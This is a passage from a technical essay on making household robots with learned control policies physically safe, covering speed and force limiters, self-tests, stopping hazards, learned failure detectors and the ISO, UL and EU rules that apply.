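Here c is the child's running speed, t the limiter's reaction time, b the braking rate and g the gap that must remain. The first term is how far the child runs before the arm stops, and the next two are how far the kettle travels. Suppose the child runs at 2 metres a second, the limiter reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes at 2 metres per second every second, and the gap is 50 centimetres. A kettle moving at 1.5 metres a second then needs 2.9 metres of clear space, and one moving at 0.25 metres a second needs 1.0 metre.

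In most kitchens the robot would therefore carry a full kettle slowly whenever anyone else was in the room. If a child could come through a door 1.5 metres away that the sensor can't see past, the limit would be about 0.6 metres a second even in an empty kitchen. The limit also depends on how fast the child is assumed to run. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, refers to a standard on how fast parts of the body approach a machine. A footnote tells designers to consider whether those figures suit children and elderly people.

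The distance sensor doesn't have to recognise people. A laser scanner can measure the distance to any moving object, and the limiter can treat each one as a child, though the arm will then slow down for a cat too. A network that distinguished children from cats would avoid those delays, but a child's safety would again depend on a trained network. Neither approach protects a child hidden behind a cupboard door.

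A force limiter takes the torque, or turning force, at the arm's joints, subtracts the part needed to hold up and accelerate the arm, and treats the rest as contact. It must allow for the load, since a two-kilogram kettle produces the same torque as someone pressing down on the gripper with about 20 newtons. The limiter can keep the arm from crushing a person against the worktop, but it does little about boiling water, which can scald a child without the arm touching them.

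### Why the limiter needs self-tests

The limiter's own hardware can fail at random. As with the oven's stored temperature, a single flipped bit could raise its limit, for example from 250 to 1,274 millimetres a second. The limiter would then hardly slow the swing.

Suppose 100,000 robots each work two hours a day, and each policy commands a dangerous swing once in 1,000 hours. That makes 73,000 faithful but dangerous swings a year. Suppose also that each limiter has 100 FIT of dangerous failures, stays powered for ten years, and has no self-tests. The average share of limiters out of action over that time is

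λT/2 = 10⁻⁷ × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.44%

About 320 swings a year would get past them. If self-tests detected 90% of the failures and the robot stopped promptly whenever a test failed, only about 32 would. The classical tests are therefore useful again, because they were designed to find faults in conventional controls like the limiter.

Protective functions outside the policy may also need to meet the stricter software class. Under IEC's 2007 rule, the oven's cut-out was only class B because a relay had to weld before the cut-out was needed. A policy without safety credit may command a dangerous swing with nothing else broken, so the same rule puts the limiter in class C, or under Table R.2 in the current edition.

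### Keeping the two kinds of software apart

The policy's computer must be able to reach the motors only through the limiter, and errors in the policy's software must not change the limiter's memory or delay its program. Partitioning, as defined in the 2025 amendment to IEC 60335-1, could achieve this on one chip, but giving the limiter its own small processor is probably easier.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* requires engineers to look for faults that disable both parts at once and faults that spread from one to the other. A joint sensor shared by the policy and the limiter is an example of the first kind. If it sticks at 40 degrees, the limiter calculates a speed of zero however fast the arm is moving, so the limiter should have a second sensor.

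Ordinary messages can also defeat the separation. Suppose the limiter allows 1.5 metres a second when the gripper is empty, and the policy's software reports whether it is. If the network mistakes a kettle for an empty gripper, the software faithfully reports that mistake and the limiter allows the higher speed. Functional software may request a stricter limit but should never be able to relax one. The limiter could instead weigh the load itself or treat every load as a full kettle.

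### Hazards that a limit cannot express

A robot lowers a plastic bowl onto a hot hob at 0.1 metres a second, pressing with a few newtons, while nobody is within two metres. The limiter would get the same readings if the robot put the bowl on the worktop beside the hob. The bowl melts and may catch fire after the arm has moved away. A robot that slowly hands a knife to a child can move exactly as it would when handing over a spoon.

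A limiter treats a safe scene and a dangerous one alike if both produce the same measurements. For a limit to work, some measured quantity must differ between the two early enough for the robot to react. Some threshold must also stop the dangerous action without blocking too much useful work.

| Danger | What the limiter could measure | What it would miss or block |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings a kettle past a child | Speed and distance | Misses a child the sensor can't see |
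| The arm presses someone against the worktop | Joint torque | Misses injuries from a sharp edge at low force |
| The robot pours boiling water over a hand | Tilt of the kettle | Blocks pouring into a cup, which needs the same tilt |
| The robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot hob | Temperature of the surface | Blocks putting a steel pan there |
| The robot hands a child a knife | Height of the person | Misses a tall child, blocks a seated adult |
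| The robot brings someone the wrong tablets | None of the usual quantities | Misses the danger altogether |

The sensors and the kitchen partly determine which hazards can be measured. A barcode reader could check the packet of tablets against a list, but not the tablets inside. Knives could stay in a drawer that the robot can't open. An induction hob wouldn't heat the plastic bowl, although the hob's glass may still be hot from an earlier pan.

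Some changes outside the policy remove a danger before any monitor has to act. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A locking lid on the kettle would reduce the danger when the robot swings it fast, stops suddenly or drops it. The manufacturer could also decide that the robot won't carry hot liquids.

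### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary robot can still hurt someone. If the arm stops with a kettle at the height of a child's face, the child can run into it. If the arm stops while pouring water over someone's hand, the water keeps flowing until the robot turns the kettle upright.

Hard braking can also spill the water. While a kettle slows steadily, the water surface tilts at an angle whose tangent is the braking rate divided by gravity. At 2 metres per second squared, the water in a kettle 15 centimetres wide rises about 1.5 centimetres up one side. At 10 metres per second squared, it rises more than 7 centimetres, and it can slosh higher when the braking begins. A gentler stop keeps the water in but requires more distance, so the speed limit has to be low enough to allow for that distance.

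Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must be as quick as possible "without creating additional risks". The machine must not drop anything it is holding, even when the power fails. After a normal stop the machine must cut power to its motors, but the regulation allows an operational stop with the power on if the control system monitors and maintains the stopped state. A robot holding boiling water would often need that kind of stop, along with a gripper that stays closed without power.

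Robots that balance are harder to stop safely. Suppose a two-legged robot's centre of mass is one metre above its feet and it leans by 2 degrees when its motors lose power. If it tips like a rigid pole, its lean after t seconds is roughly

2° × cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is now the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of one metre. That gives 5 degrees after half a second and 23 degrees after one second, by which time the robot is falling with the kettle in its hand.

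So the balancing software has to keep running during a stop, which makes it part of the protective function. If a trained network does the balancing, the safe state again depends on a trained policy, and a limiter for the arm alone can't change that. A wide wheeled base avoids the problem. Otherwise, the manufacturer might use a conventional balance controller for standing still, or have the robot put the kettle down and crouch before it cuts the power. The draft revision of ISO 13482 lists stability control with speed and force control among the requirements for safety-related control systems, and has a separate clause on instability while carrying loads.

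### Learned failure detectors

Because no simple limit covers the knife or the bowl, a manufacturer may want a monitor trained to recognise problems. Researchers have built several for vision-language-action policies, which are large neural networks that turn images and written instructions into movements.

*SAFE* (2025) runs such a policy on many tasks, records each run, and labels it 1 if the robot failed the task and 0 if it succeeded. It then trains a detector on these recordings, which include values from inside the policy's network, to produce a failure score at each moment. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *SAFE* trains the detector on some tasks and tests it on different ones.

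*SAFE* sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that limits false alarms. In a simple version, the developers might record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of those scores. The next successful run then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, provided it comes from the same conditions. The method doesn't limit the share of failures the detector misses. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a household robot, which would stop needlessly about once a day if it did twenty tasks a day.

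The guarantee also weakens when the robot takes on a new task. *FailureSpot* (2026) tests this with three policies on ten long simulated tasks, with fifty runs per task. It calibrates its threshold on successful runs from three of the tasks and applies it to the other seven. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing moments that the detector flags and the share of normal moments that it does not flag. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%. *FailureSpot* also records how early in a failed run each alarm comes. For a kettle, an early alarm is essential because the arm can reach a child in a fraction of a second.

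The policies in this test completed 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of their runs, so failures were common. A detector that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs would be correct in about 94% of its alarms with the weakest policy, but in fewer than 2% with a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs. As policies improve, owners would see mostly false alarms and might switch the detector off.

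*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, ACC and LLMD. ACC responds to erratic behaviour and catches many failures, including some in which the robot behaves dangerously. LLMD doesn't depend on erratic behaviour and can give an earlier warning. *VLA-FAIL* tested each policy in about 80 runs on real-world tasks such as stacking objects and opening a drawer. Each signal did well on some tasks, but only the combination did well on nearly all. However, the kettle swing could be smooth and look purposeful, which would give ACC little to react to.

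*SAFECAST* (2026) notes that these policies remain sensitive to differences between training and use. It trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered scenes to test whether this makes them more robust. A manufacturer could do the same with scenes of dim kitchens and backlit children.

The detector's scores depend on which runs are labelled as failures. Under the labels in *SAFE*, a robot that swings a kettle past a child's face and puts it on the table has succeeded. Training on such runs would teach the detector to give the swing a low failure score. A manufacturer could label runs for danger instead, but people would have to judge what was dangerous, and the recordings would have to include near misses.

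### When the detector is wrong

A learned detector can also compute its output correctly and still be dangerously wrong. Suppose its threshold is 0.6 and it scores the kettle swing at 0.1. If its weights are intact and its processor works, every self-test passes and the robot continues the swing.

The detector may also share the policy's blind spots. If the internal values of the policy's network are nearly the same for a backlit child as for an empty kitchen, a detector that reads only those values can't tell the two scenes apart. Suppose this happens in 20% of dangerous swings, and the detector catches 95% of the rest. It then misses 24% of all dangerous swings. A detector with its own camera, or one that measures distance, could miss fewer.

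A manufacturer can test a detector by staging dangerous scenes with a dummy, whereas testing the policy means waiting millions of hours for dangerous movements to occur by chance. About 300 independent scenes without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of dangerous scenes. But the staged scenes need to represent the scenes in which this policy goes wrong, and nobody has a full list of them.

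The detector should be able to tighten the robot's restrictions but never loosen them. A high score could slow the arm or make the robot ask before handing over a knife, while a low score would leave the speed limit unchanged. A wrong "safe" result then makes the robot no more dangerous than it would be without the detector, as long as nobody relaxes the other measures because the detector is there. For the knife, however, there may be no other measure. The detector is then the protective function, and it is difficult to prove that a trained network is safe.

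### Robot standards and the Machinery Regulation

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, has a clause on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, according to its table of contents (ISO, 2014). BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* describes two aims, making incorrect decisions less likely and minimising the risk of injury when one occurs. A better policy helps with the first aim, and a limiter helps with the second. The guide also mentions speed limits, safe stopping near obstacles, and sensors that keep the robot within an allowed space. A companion report has tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions, according to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*.

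The revision excludes cleaning robots that the appliance standards already cover, but it applies to a robot with several uses if any of them is within its scope. It defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the definition gives no number for the limiter. The 2024 draft doesn't list machine learning among its main changes, which concern cybersecurity, lifts, wearable robots and the removal of personal carriers. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval.

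UL 3300, a North American standard for service and consumer robots, covers a product's robotic function and supplements the standard for its other functions, according to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025). A tea-making robot might therefore also have to meet an appliance standard. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* describes a requirement that the robot cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse, with safeguards for mobility and for handling objects. That wording is broad enough to include the bowl and the knife, but does not specify how a manufacturer would detect them.

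The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, puts systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" in a separate category. Under the recitals, published by the Council of the EU (2023), a third party should assess these systems, partly because they are opaque and depend on data. Conventional logic units for safety functions, and devices that detect people, are in another list with different procedures. A limiter with a laser scanner would probably belong in that list, but one that relied on a network to recognise children might need the third-party assessment. The policy itself would need neither procedure if it performed no safety function.

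It isn't clear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define the term, although most machine-learning systems adapt only during training. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, and it is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

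The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined "task and movement space". A limiter can enforce the movement space by checking the arm's position, but this check does not cover the bowl on the hob, which concerns the task. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* adds that users, rather than manufacturers, often decide what a robot does and where.

The regulation may not apply to a home robot, because it excludes household appliances covered by EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a robot that carries kettles and folds laundry counts as a household appliance. If it does, the appliance standards matter more, and they have no special category for protective functions that use machine learning.

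*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* has since changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital omnibus on AI enters into force*. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) also clarifies that AI used only for convenience or performance is not a safety component under the AI Act, but any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is. A manufacturer that calls its policy functional would therefore have to show that the rest of the robot protects people when the policy goes wrong. A limiter could plausibly provide that protection against the fast swing, but not against the knife.
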